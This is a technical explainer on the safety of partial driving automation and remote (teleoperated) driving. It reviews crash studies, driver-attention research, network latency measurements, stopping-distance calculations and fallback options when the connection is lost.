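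In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organization, compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, with and without driver assistance features. Nissans with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding cruise control and lane centering made no further difference. BMWs with warning and braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding the rest of the partial automation package brought no statistically significant further reduction.

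Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so thousands of parking-lot scrapes could have masked a benefit on highways. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) looked for that benefit in police reports from 17 states. She counted only crashes in which the car rear-ended another vehicle or drifted out of its lane, since partial automation might prevent these. She then calculated crash rates per mile, adjusting for factors including the driver's age and sex.

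At first sight, Nissan's system looked effective on highways. Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less, where drivers rarely use the system and its lane centering often doesn't work:

| Nissans with partial automation, compared with | Highways | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking alone (rear-end crashes) | −26% | −43% |
| Lane departure prevention alone (lane departure crashes) | −25% | −31% |

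The reduction was smaller on highways, but it should have been larger there if the system were preventing the crashes. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the reduction. Better headlights may well be the reason, because Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have them, and the reduction in lane departure crashes on highways reached 43% in the dark. BMW's system showed no significant benefit on either type of road. Cicchino left out rear-end crashes for BMW because the cars with partial automation also had a better emergency braking system.

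Neither study could determine whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and both covered old systems that required the driver to hold the wheel. The evidence on newer systems is not much better. Cicchino cites a study of GM's hands-free Super Cruise that found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways. Another study found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they crashed less. These findings don't show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall, but nobody has shown a benefit like the one IIHS found for Waymo's driverless cars.

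### What drivers do when the car steers

One possible reason for the missing benefit is that drivers pay less attention when the car does more. To study this, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people cars for a month, as described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

In one study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo S90 whose system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Volvo updated the software during the study, so the researchers divided the volunteers into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

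In the other study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a little over 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on. The car issued 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles. Drivers took about 3 seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. In 72 cases they responded too slowly and the warnings escalated. In 16 of those cases, the car eventually locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

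Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first warnings rose by 26% while escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond before warnings escalated, but they also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each warning. A fall in escalated warnings therefore doesn't necessarily mean that drivers are paying more attention.

These response times are also a rough guide to Level 3 takeovers. Three seconds is well within the 10 seconds that R157 allows, but nudging a wheel is much easier than putting down a laptop, working out what is happening and steering around a crash. About 2% of the Tesla warnings escalated even though the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so a Level 3 system has to be designed to cope when some drivers don't respond in time.

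Carmakers could do more to keep drivers alert. IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024 and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work to Do* (2024). Sharing the steering with the driver may also help. BlueCruise stays on when the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop centering the car, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The NTSB cites research in which shared steering kept drivers more engaged, though only when they had to hold the wheel.

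### The BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in early 2024 show how inattention and sensor limits can combine. In San Antonio, a Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise on was traveling at almost 75 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of a highway, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. in a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit, another Mach-E going about 72 mph (116 km/h) hit two stationary cars and killed both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford's driver nor the car itself braked or steered before the impact.

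The San Antonio driver had been looking at the car's central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds he looked at the road three times, for a total of 1 second. A glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset Ford's 5-second timer, so the system classified him as attentive. Over the last 30 seconds he had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds.

Euro NCAP, the European program that rates car safety, has a stricter requirement for its top ratings. The car must warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under that rule, the car would have had to warn the San Antonio driver before the crash. It's less clear that another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, since the car that hit the Honda had already warned its own driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact.

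The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking through the windshield, and when NTSB investigators held a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, that car's system made the same mistake. The NTSB reported that IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favorably against its competitors, so these weaknesses did not come from an unusually poor system.

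KVIA reports that Ford emphasizes the NTSB found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise." This is compatible with the NTSB's findings, which criticized the system's design rather than its manufacture. Shepardson reports for Reuters that federal regulators had three open investigations of BlueCruise at the time.

Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford also announced in December 2026 that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise. That is more than three times Waymo's driverless distance, but a mileage figure is useful for judging safety only alongside a complete count of crashes, which Ford doesn't have. The data its cars send back don't include whether an airbag went off, so Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

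The federal crash reports also can't be used to rank Ford's and Tesla's systems. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents involving Level 2 systems and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the national total. Much of the gap probably comes from better detection, because Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically.

Better emergency braking should prevent some of these crashes even when the driver isn't looking. From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), including at night. At higher speeds, the brakes must activate but don't have to prevent the collision. The highway speed on the example trip is 62 mph, though many drivers go faster.

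### Level 2 on city streets

Some Level 2 systems now work in cities as well. Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro can drive from starting point to destination through city traffic, DeMattia reports, as long as the driver watches the road and holds the wheel. In *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, King (2026) liked being able to nudge the car through tricky situations that other systems would handle poorly. BMW's city assistant does less, and began in Germany with stopping at red lights. Tesla's equivalent is Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Tesla added "Supervised" after experts and regulators complained that the original name was misleading.

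At best, one of these systems could do all the steering on the example trip, covering 100% of both distance and time, but the driver would still have to watch the road for all 21 minutes. A Level 3 highway system does much less of the driving, but the driver can look away while it is in control.

Even a system this capable may not be close to a driverless taxi. Suppose the driver has to step in once every 1,000 km to prevent a crash. An owner who drives 15,000 km a year would do this about 15 times a year, and might well come to trust the car. A fleet of 4,000 taxis, each covering 200 km a day, would need 800 interventions a day, and without a driver any of those situations could end in a crash.

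Federal investigations suggest that Tesla's self-driving software still needs a driver's supervision. In 2025, regulators opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. In 2026, regulators also upgraded an older investigation, covering 3.2 million cars, into crashes where the software failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility.

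The supervising driver can also cause a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The crash is therefore weak evidence against the software, but it shows that a supervised car's safety still depends on the person who can override it.

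Elon Musk plans to turn hundreds of thousands of Teslas already on the road into fully automated cars. If that works, they will be Level 4 cars on city streets, and Tesla will need a crash record from driving without supervisors before anyone can compare their safety with that of Waymo's cars.

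## Working out how much delay remote driving can bear

A remote driver could handle the 15 minutes of city streets in the example trip with nobody in the driver's seat. But the remote driver sees everything late, and the car responds late to every command. The acceptable delay depends on speed, because the car keeps moving while the pictures and commands are in transit.

### One picture and one command

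Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road. The car's camera films the scene, and an onboard computer compresses the video (encoding) because raw video would overload the mobile connection. A modem sends the compressed video over the uplink, the direction from the car to the network. At the office, another computer decompresses it (decoding), and the screen shows it at the next refresh. The driver sees the pedestrian and presses the brake. That command travels over the downlink to the car, where actuators, the devices that work the brakes and steering, carry it out.

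Engineers use three different measures of delay in this loop:

- **One-way delay** is the time data takes to cross the network in one direction.
- **Glass-to-glass latency** runs from light entering the camera to the picture appearing on the screen, so it includes the uplink.
- **Total control delay** adds the time for the driver's command to reach the car and take effect. It leaves out the driver's own reaction time.

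Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) at the University of Luxembourg measured the delay over the whole remote-driving loop on a commercial 5G network in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*. They put motion sensors on the steering wheels at the desk and in the car, and a light in front of the camera.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
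| Camera | about 120 ms |
| Processing in the car | 39 ms |
| Uplink | 15 ms |
| Processing at the desk | 11 ms |
| Screen | 8 ms |
| **Glass-to-glass latency** | **193 ms** |
| Reading the desk's steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing at the desk | 10 ms |
| Downlink | 10 ms |
| Processing in the car | 10 ms |
| Steering actuator | about 270 ms |
| **Command to steering movement** | **306 ms** |
| **Total control delay** | **499 ms** |

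The network accounted for only about 25 ms of the total delay, and switching from 4G to 5G cut the median total from 516 to 498 ms. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a network delay of 15 ms for a car that takes half a second to respond.

The camera and actuator figures are less certain than the others, because the team estimated them by subtracting the other stages from the totals. The car was also parked during the test. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier test by the same team, found that the steering responded about 163 ms sooner when the car was rolling, since moving tires are easier to turn. The earlier test gave much longer delays overall, with medians above 750 ms, but its sensor registered a movement only when a magnet on the wheel passed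 it. The newer sensors detect the start of the movement, so the figure of about 300 ms is more reliable. Neither test timed the brakes, which a company would have to measure separately.

### From delay to stopping distance

The distance a remotely driven car covers because of the delay, before it starts to brake, is:

extra distance = speed × total control delay

The car keeps moving toward a pedestrian while the video is on its way to the remote driver's screen and while the brake command travels back. A total control delay of 300 ms adds 4.2 m to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 8.3 m at 100 km/h.

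A well-built system could probably achieve a delay of 300 ms, although the Luxembourg car was slower. Glass-to-glass latency of about 175 ms and a command delay of 17 ms, both close to measurements described below, would leave a little over 100 ms for the brakes to respond.

The full stopping distance also includes how far the car travels while the driver reacts and while the car brakes. The figures below assume that the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds and that the car brakes hard on a dry road, slowing at 7 m/s².

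| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction | 20.8 m | 41.7 m |
| Total control delay of 300 ms | 4.2 m | 8.3 m |
| Braking | 13.8 m | 55.1 m |
| **Remote driver** | **38.8 m** | **105.1 m** |
| **Same driver in the car** | **34.6 m** | **96.8 m** |

The delay adds 12% to the stopping distance at 50 km/h and 9% at 100 km/h. Even this small increase matters, because a car loses most of its speed in the last few meters of braking. If a driver in the car, braking from 50 km/h, would stop just short of a pedestrian, a remotely driven car would hit the pedestrian at about 27 km/h. On the highway, braking from 100 km/h, it would hit a stopped car at about 39 km/h. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, because brakes also take a moment to respond to a driver in the car.

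### Measurements on real networks

*Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed road test, in which the researchers drove 4 to 6 km loops around central Minneapolis about 70 times over six months. A person drove the car while phones on board streamed recorded camera and lidar data to a server in the same area, mostly over T-Mobile's network.

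The team used targets from the 5G Automotive Association, an industry group, of 100 ms for pictures to arrive and 20 ms for commands. It measured picture delay from when the car's computer had a frame to when the server had decoded it, which leaves out the screen's delay and probably most of the camera's. The last column below converts the share of late frames into time on the example trip's streets.

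| Video sent | Frames later than 100 ms | Share of the 15 street minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One camera, raw feed | 29.2% | 4 min 23 s |
| One camera, strong compression | 0.5% | 4 s |
| Three cameras, fixed bitrate | 13% | 1 min 57 s |
| Three cameras, adaptive bitrate | 3.6% | 33 s |

Compressed video from a single front camera nearly met the delay target, but a driver can't turn or change lanes safely with only a front view. Sending lidar data as well took far too long. Even after the team thinned out the data, the median lidar frame took 2 seconds to arrive.

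Commands were much less of a problem because they contain very little data. Their median delay was 17 ms, although more than a third missed the 20 ms target.

Uplink capacity is scarce because operators set up their networks mainly for downloads. T-Mobile averaged 527 Mbit/s down and 78 Mbit/s up, and cars in the same area have to share the uplink. When two cars sent lidar data at once, the median delay more than doubled. Lucas-Estañ (2023), in *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks*, likewise concluded that a growing fleet would have to send video at lower bitrates. She also warned that the internet connection between the network and the control center could push delay past the strictest limits, a problem that the Minneapolis team largely avoided by using a nearby server.

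ITS-G5, a short-range radio system that links vehicles to roadside units, is an alternative to the mobile network. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Modena, Italy, in which the same video packets were sent over ITS-G5 and 5G while driving at about 30 km/h. ITS-G5 delivered the packets first in 96.7% of cases, with a typical delay of 2 to 3 ms, compared with 18 to 20 ms for 5G.

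That advantage amounts to only about 20 cm of travel at 50 km/h. Coverage matters more. ITS-G5 delivered almost every packet near the roadside units but cut out abruptly where buildings blocked the signal. 5G covered the whole route, but delivery fell to about 90% in some narrow streets and complex intersections, and some stretches had intermittent gaps.

In the laboratory, the Modena system's glass-to-glass latency, the delay from camera to screen, was 150 to 160 ms without the network. The network raised it to 162 to 178 ms, which Cauchi and colleagues concluded was fast enough for safe remote driving. But that total already exceeds the 100 to 150 ms they describe as the usual target, and it excludes the time it takes for the driver's commands to reach the car and for the actuators to respond.

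The Luxembourg group was more cautious about its own car, an electric Kia. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports an average glass-to-glass latency of 202 ms and a command round trip of 47 ms, but a steering lag of up to 750 ms. The group judged the system safe below 20 km/h, a limit it inferred from the measured delays rather than from crashes in driving tests. Vay's remote drivers in Las Vegas already work on streets with limits of up to 35 mph (56 km/h), so 20 km/h isn't a general limit for remote driving.

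### Why gaps matter more than the average

Drivers can partly adapt to a constant delay by braking earlier and steering more gently, but they can't prepare for a delay that suddenly grows. When a frame is late, the previous one stays on the screen, so the driver may not notice the problem at first.

Suppose one connection always has a total control delay of 250 ms, while another has a delay of 150 ms for 99% of the time and 4 seconds for the remaining 1%. The second has the lower average, at about 189 ms. But at 50 km/h, a car on the first connection travels about 3.5 m before a command takes effect, while a car on the second sometimes travels 56 m.

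In one Minneapolis run with three cameras, the uplink capacity collapsed and the network delay per frame rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds. Such disruptions could last more than 30 seconds. When the uplink slows down, frames pile up in the car's modem and each new frame has to wait behind the old ones, so the delay keeps growing until the queue clears.

Video software can lower the bitrate when the network loses capacity, but it may do so too late. The adaptive system in Minneapolis took about 10 seconds to react to a sudden loss, even though the modem's radio data showed the problem much earlier.

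In Minneapolis, the average frame delay rose from 48 to 89 ms during handovers, when the car's connection moves from one cell to another. When the car turned, which is when the driver most needs a current picture, the connection sometimes jumped to a second cell and back within 15 seconds, adding to the delay.

The review *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes delay that is both long and variable as an unsolved problem that makes remote operation nearly impossible. The average delay helps determine the normal driving speed, but the longest delays determine how often the car has to stop by itself because the remote driver can no longer control it.

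### Experiments with drivers

Delay affects steering as well as braking. The driver reacts to where the car was a moment ago, overshoots, and then corrects the overshoot too late. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* adds that drivers lose track of where the car is, especially in curves, and have to work harder to compensate. According to its review of the research, these problems persist even at delays of 150 to 250 ms.

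Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, isolated the steering problem by replacing the human with a simple computer program that steered a simulated car at 30 km/h using only delayed video. With a measured video delay of 62 ms, the car finished all 30 runs. It finished 93% of runs at 136 ms, 50% at 211 ms and 37% at 287 ms. When the commands were also delayed by 100 ms, the completion rate at 287 ms fell to 10%.

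People can look ahead and slow down, which this program did only in a limited way, so these aren't limits for human drivers. But the experiment shows that control can break down over a fairly narrow range of delay instead of getting gradually worse.

*Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), the best-known early study of human drivers, compared driving in a simulator with no added delay, 150 ms and 300 ms. The 150 ms delay did little harm. At 300 ms, people drove clearly worse in hard tasks, such as steering around traffic cones, but often coped in simple or slow ones.

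The main recent study is *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), from Munich. In it, 25 people each made five simulated drives past hazards that included a rolling obstacle, pedestrians and a construction site. One drive had no added delay and sharp video at 9,000 kbit/s. The other four combined an added delay of 100 or 300 ms with video at 2,000 or 500 kbit/s.

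The researchers' system had a 413 ms delay before they added any, so the effective delays ran from 413 to about 700 ms. The paper calls this glass-to-glass latency, but the researchers measured it by injecting a steering command and timing how long its effect took to appear on the screen. The measurement includes the time taken to send the command as well as the time taken to return the picture, so it is closer to total control delay. The right comparison is therefore with Luxembourg's 499 ms, not its 193 ms.

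The effects on driving were fairly small:

- **Steering:** drivers reversed the direction of the wheel more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms.
- **Speed:** with 300 ms added and video at 2,000 kbit/s, average speed stayed within 2 km/h of the best case. With the same delay and 500 kbit/s, the researchers could not establish this.
- **Crashes:** the crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 ms added as with 100 ms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 7.6.
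- **Workload:** drivers reported more effort and mental demand in the worst condition than in the best.

The crash result is compatible with anything from slightly fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. The speed result is also less reassuring than it looks, because a driver who doesn't slow down when the delay is longer needs more distance to stop.

Trautmannsheimer and colleagues rely most on heart measurements, which they interpret as an early sign of overload. Those figures need checking because the results list both a higher heart rate and a longer time between beats at the longer delay, when a higher heart rate normally means a shorter time between beats.

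The study also had no condition with a short delay, so it can't show how much the first 413 ms of delay harmed driving. The added delays were constant, without the gaps and handovers of a real network. The participants were mostly young men from a university, and average speeds were only about 23 km/h. The results do suggest that people can drive slowly with a steady delay of more than half a second if the picture is good enough, but they provide little evidence about driving at 50 km/h in traffic.

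Some of the limits quoted in this field rest on even weaker evidence. Provost and colleagues cite a finding, from a 2002 paper on multiplayer computer games, that performance starts to suffer at 100 ms of delay and becomes unacceptable beyond 500 ms.

### What the remedies can do

**Faster hardware** would reduce delay the most on a car like Luxembourg's. The camera and steering actuator caused about 390 ms of the 499 ms delay, so halving both would bring the total down to about 304 ms. A network with no delay would save only 25 ms.

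**Using several networks at once** can fill the gaps. According to Deutsche Telekom, Vay's cars use more than one mobile network, so if one is too weak, the signal can still get through on another. If two networks each failed independently 1% of the time, both would be down only 0.01% of the time. On the example trip's streets, that would cut the gaps from 9 seconds to less than a tenth of a second. In practice the failures often coincide, because a tunnel blocks every network and a crowd overloads them all.

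Delay also depends on how the car uses the networks. If it splits each frame between two of them, the frame is complete only when the slower part arrives. Fezeu and colleagues instead switched the whole stream to whichever network was working better. In their example, the delay stayed below 100 ms except when capacity dropped too suddenly for the system to predict.

**Low-latency queueing**, known as L4S, prevents long queues from forming. When packets start to wait, network equipment marks them. The receiver reports the marks to the sender, which then lowers its bitrate.

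Vay tested L4S in 2023 by remotely driving a car at its Berlin test center from Barcelona, over a cell deliberately loaded with other traffic. Globisch, Feneyrou and Gonzalez Tejeria report in *Deep Dive* that data queued for more than a second without L4S. With it, the video delay never exceeded 200 ms, even though the data traveled about 5,000 km via Sweden and London. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single demonstration by a company with an interest in the outcome.

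The gains were smaller in an independent test on emulated mobile conditions. Alioua, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Fake It No More*, replayed a recording of Verizon's 4G network and sent real video over it. L4S cut 95th-percentile queueing delay from 36 to 23 ms, but the sending rate also fell by 42%, from 3.0 to 1.7 Mbit/s. Freezes per 140-second run fell from 17 to 15, and total frozen time fell from 6.3 to 5.9 seconds. The recording included moments with no connection, when no queueing method could get video through.

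L4S also needs support from the part of the network where the queue forms. *L4Span* (Wan and Jamieson, 2025) shows that L4S does little on a 5G network whose base stations don't report their queues. Software that adds these reports reduced one-way delay by up to 98% in the paper's tests. However, it marks data traveling to the phone, and a remotely driven car sends most of its data the other way. T-Mobile began rolling out L4S across its American 5G network in 2025. *T‑Mobile Is First to Unlock L4S in Wireless* (Saw, 2025) reports that Vay's drivers felt as if they were in the car, but gives no delay figures.

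**Lower speed** compensates for delay on any network. A car with a 500 ms delay at 30 km/h travels the same extra 4.2 m as one with a 300 ms delay at 50 km/h, and its braking distance is much shorter. Slowing down adds little travel time on streets where the car spends much of its time at lights. On the highway part of the example trip, slowing from 100 to 60 km/h would add 4 minutes and make the car much slower than the traffic around it.

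**Predicted displays** estimate what the driver would see without the delay. The simplest versions use the car's speed and steering to shift the picture or mark the car's current position on it, which can help the driver steer. According to *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026), such overlays don't recover the visual information missing because of the delay. Newer systems generate whole future frames, but a child who runs out from behind a van after the last frame left the car won't be in the prediction. A convincing picture of an empty road could be worse than a delayed picture, so predicted displays don't justify raising the speed limit.

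**Choosing routes for coverage** means mapping the delay street by street and avoiding the worst places, such as turns where the connection switches between cells. A company could also pay for roadside radio at a few difficult intersections, as Cauchi and colleagues suggest. But every street it excludes makes door-to-door service harder, because a passenger may live there.

### Setting a speed limit from measured delay

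A company can use its own measurements to set a limit for each street:

1. **Measure the route.** Drive every street at the hours when the service will run, using the same car, modem and desk. Record how old the picture on the screen is at each moment, letting its age keep rising during a freeze. Add the measured delays of the commands and brakes.
2. **Choose a maximum delay, *T*.** This should be near the top of the measured range, not the average. Above *T*, the car must begin a stop by itself. If the delay exceeds *T* for 0.1% of the time, that is about 0.9 seconds per example trip. A brief stop on every trip would be far too many, so the company would need a better connection or different streets.
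3. **Find the clear distance, *S*.** This is how far ahead the driver can count on the road being clear. It is short beside parked cars and longer on an open road.
4. **Calculate the highest speed at which the car can stop within *S*.** With reaction time *r* and braking rate *a*, the stopping distance is *v*(*r* + *T*) + *v*²/2*a*. Setting this equal to *S* gives *v* = √(*a*²(*r* + *T*)² + 2*aS*) − *a*(*r* + *T*).
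5. **Repeat the calculation for bad weather.** With *T* at 0.5 seconds and 35 m of clear road, the limit falls from 44 km/h to 38 km/h if a wet road reduces the braking rate from 7 to 4 m/s².
6. **Test the steering.** On a closed course, have trained drivers take curves and avoid obstacles at the calculated speed, with the delay set to *T* and with realistic variation. Compare them with the same people driving from inside the car, and lower the limit if they do worse.
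7. **Enforce the limit in the car.** The software should slow the car as the delay approaches *T*, and the company should repeat the measurements when the network or the number of cars changes.

With the same reaction time and dry-road braking as before, step 4 gives these limits:

| Maximum delay | 15 m clear | 35 m clear | 97 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (driver in the car) | 27 km/h | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
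| 0.3 s | 24 km/h | 46 km/h | 95 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 22 km/h | 44 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 1 s | 19 km/h | 39 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 2 s | 14 km/h | 31 km/h | 71 km/h |

These figures are upper limits because they cover only braking in a straight line. Even with a delay of half a second, the calculation allows 44 km/h on an ordinary street, more than twice the speed the Luxembourg team considered safe for its car. The steering test in step 6 is needed to resolve that difference, and it matters even more on the highway, where the calculation allows 91 km/h. The Munich drivers averaged about 23 km/h and the simulated car in Khalil and Kwon's experiment was set to 30 km/h, so neither study supports remote driving near highway speed.

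## What the car does when the connection is lost

On a slow connection, the remote driver still controls the car, but with a delay. When the connection fails completely, a car without any automation has nobody driving it. The remote driver's video freezes and their pedals stop working, while a car going 50 km/h still covers 14 m every second. Equipment on board has to carry out a response that engineers planned in advance.

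That equipment needs a rule for when a gap in the connection counts as a loss. Many gaps close by themselves, so a car that braked for every missing packet of data would make little progress. But a car that waits one second at 50 km/h travels 14 m with no one in control. Engineers call the longest gap that an application can tolerate its survival time. The Next G Alliance's *Application*, a set of requirements from a North American industry group, gives a survival time of 1 to 50 ms for teleoperated driving.

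Vay found its own limits through more than 1,000 tests on private ground, adding various delays while its drivers carried out maneuvers (Hans, Walter and Ross, 2024, *Our teledriving-first approach*). Its cars now slow down, and stop if necessary, depending on how large the delay is and how long it lasts.

### Why driver aids can't take over

Many cars already have automatic emergency braking and lane centering, but these can't cover for the missing driver, as Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*. Emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and even then it may only soften the impact. It doesn't steer or respond to traffic lights. Lane centering is a Level 2 feature, so a person has to supervise it, and the only person who was watching the road has just lost the video feed.

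When the connection is lost, the car has to brake, because otherwise it will soon leave its lane, whether its wheels point straight ahead or stay at their last angle. The engineers have to choose how hard it brakes.

### The danger from behind

Braking hard shortens the distance the car travels unguided, but it surprises the driver behind. Drivers expect the car in front to brake for a red light or a child in the road, but they can't see that it has lost its connection.

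Suppose two cars are traveling at 50 km/h and both brake equally hard. They need the same distance to stop once they are braking, so the follower avoids a collision only if the gap is at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts:

gap needed = speed × reaction time

A gap of 15 m is enough for a following driver who reacts within about 1.1 seconds, but a driver who takes 2 seconds needs 28 m. If that driver has only 15 m and both cars brake at 3.41 m/s², they collide with a speed difference of about 25 km/h.

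Brettin, Braun and their co-authors used drone recordings of a straight urban road with a 50 km/h limit to see how often real drivers leave too small a gap. They selected the video frames in which one vehicle was clearly following another, and left out pairs with a pedestrian or cyclist alongside or between them. This gave them about 186,000 starting scenes with real speeds and distances. In each scene, they simulated the lead vehicle losing its connection and braking to a stop.

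They used two models of the following driver. In the sudden braking model, the driver does nothing during the reaction time and then brakes at a constant 3.41 m/s². In the intelligent driver model, which researchers use to simulate traffic, the driver adjusts the braking to the gap and the speeds, and so often brakes more gently at first. They ran both models with the lead vehicle braking at 3.41 m/s² and at half that rate.

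| Follower's reaction time | Lead brakes at 3.41 m/s²: sudden braking | Lead brakes at 3.41 m/s²: intelligent driver | Half that braking: sudden braking | Half that braking: intelligent driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 s | 8.1% | 8.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 s | 27.4% | 46.7% | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| 2 s | 49.0% | 73.1% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 2.5 s | 65.1% | 86.1% | 37.4% | 82.6% |

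These percentages are shares of start scenes that ended in a collision, and Brettin and colleagues stress that they are not crash frequencies. The simulation doesn't model how often connections fail or how often someone follows a remotely driven car closely. Successive frames of the same two vehicles are also nearly identical, so one tailgater can add many scenes to the count. With a reaction time of zero, for example, all 63 collisions came from a single pair of vehicles.

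Reaction time also matters a great deal. The cited times of 2 and 2.5 seconds are design values, which engineers choose to cover nearly all drivers, so a typical driver would probably react sooner. Automatic emergency braking in the following car could also prevent many of the collisions, but the simulation leaves it out because nobody knows how many drivers have it and keep it switched on.

The collision rate changed little when both vehicles could brake at 6.5 m/s² instead of 3.41 m/s², which may be mild for an emergency. With a 1-second reaction time and the intelligent driver model, the rate was 10%, compared with 9% in the table. This fits the simple formula, in which the braking rate cancels out as long as both drivers brake equally hard.

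A company therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how many crashes to expect. The simulation does show that a hard stop can cause a collision in ordinary city traffic, without any unusual combination of events. These collisions would add to existing ones, since human drivers rarely brake hard for no visible reason. There is less harm if the car is empty, but the impact can still injure the driver behind or push the car onto the sidewalk. If a truck hits a car with a passenger inside, even a low-speed collision is more likely to be fatal than one between two cars.

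### Four ways to stop

A company can choose among four fallbacks. The distances below assume braking at 3.41 m/s² for the hard stop and the corridor, and half that for the gentle stop.

| Fallback | What the car needs | Weakness on a street at 50 km/h | Weakness on a highway at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop in lane | Brakes that work without the connection | The driver behind may react too late | The car ends up standing in fast traffic |
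| Gentle stop in lane | The same brakes and a longer clear road | It rolls 57 m and may hit something in front | It rolls 226 m and may leave its lane |
| Free corridor | Steering that can follow a stored path | Parked cars and roadworks obstruct the path | Other drivers move into the 113 m ahead |
| Pulling over by itself | Sensors, driving software and backup systems | There may be no free space at the curb | It may have to cross several lanes to a shoulder |

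**A hard stop** from 50 km/h takes 28 m. Beyerer, Doll and colleagues write in *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* that full braking can make the tires lose their grip. On a highway, the stopped car remains a danger even after the car directly behind has avoided it, because every later driver must avoid it too. The two BlueCruise crashes show that both a distracted driver and a car's sensors can miss a stopped car.

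A gentle stop gives the following driver more time to react. If the lead car brakes at half the follower's rate, a 15 m gap at 50 km/h is enough even for a driver who takes almost 3 seconds to react. But the lead car rolls twice as far with nobody watching the road. If its wheels point straight ahead at the start of a bend with a radius of 100 m, it is about 4 m off course (more than the width of a lane) after 28 m and about 15 m off course after 57 m.

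**A free corridor** is the path the car would follow if the connection failed at a given moment. Researchers in Munich developed the idea of showing this path to the remote driver, who has to keep it clear at all times. The car needs enough steering control to stay on the path while it brakes.

It is hard to choose how long the corridor should be. A long one lets the car brake gently, but the remote driver may have to go annoyingly slowly to keep it clear, and may be unable to do so on a narrow street with parked cars. A short one forces the car to brake hard, which again risks a collision from behind. A pedestrian hidden by a van can also step into a corridor that looked empty, and because the video is delayed, the corridor may no longer be clear by the time the driver sees it.

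Vay's remote drivers see something similar on their screens. Hans and Adamy describe lines that mark the car's planned path plus an extra meter on each side. But the extra meter helps drivers keep away from parked cars whose doors might open, and Hans and Adamy don't say that the lines show a stopping path.

**An on-board system that can pull over** is the only one of the four that can respond to what happens after the connection fails. It can check for a vehicle close behind, brake more gently if the road ahead is clear, and steer around someone who steps into the road. This requires much of the sensing, prediction and backup equipment of a driverless car.

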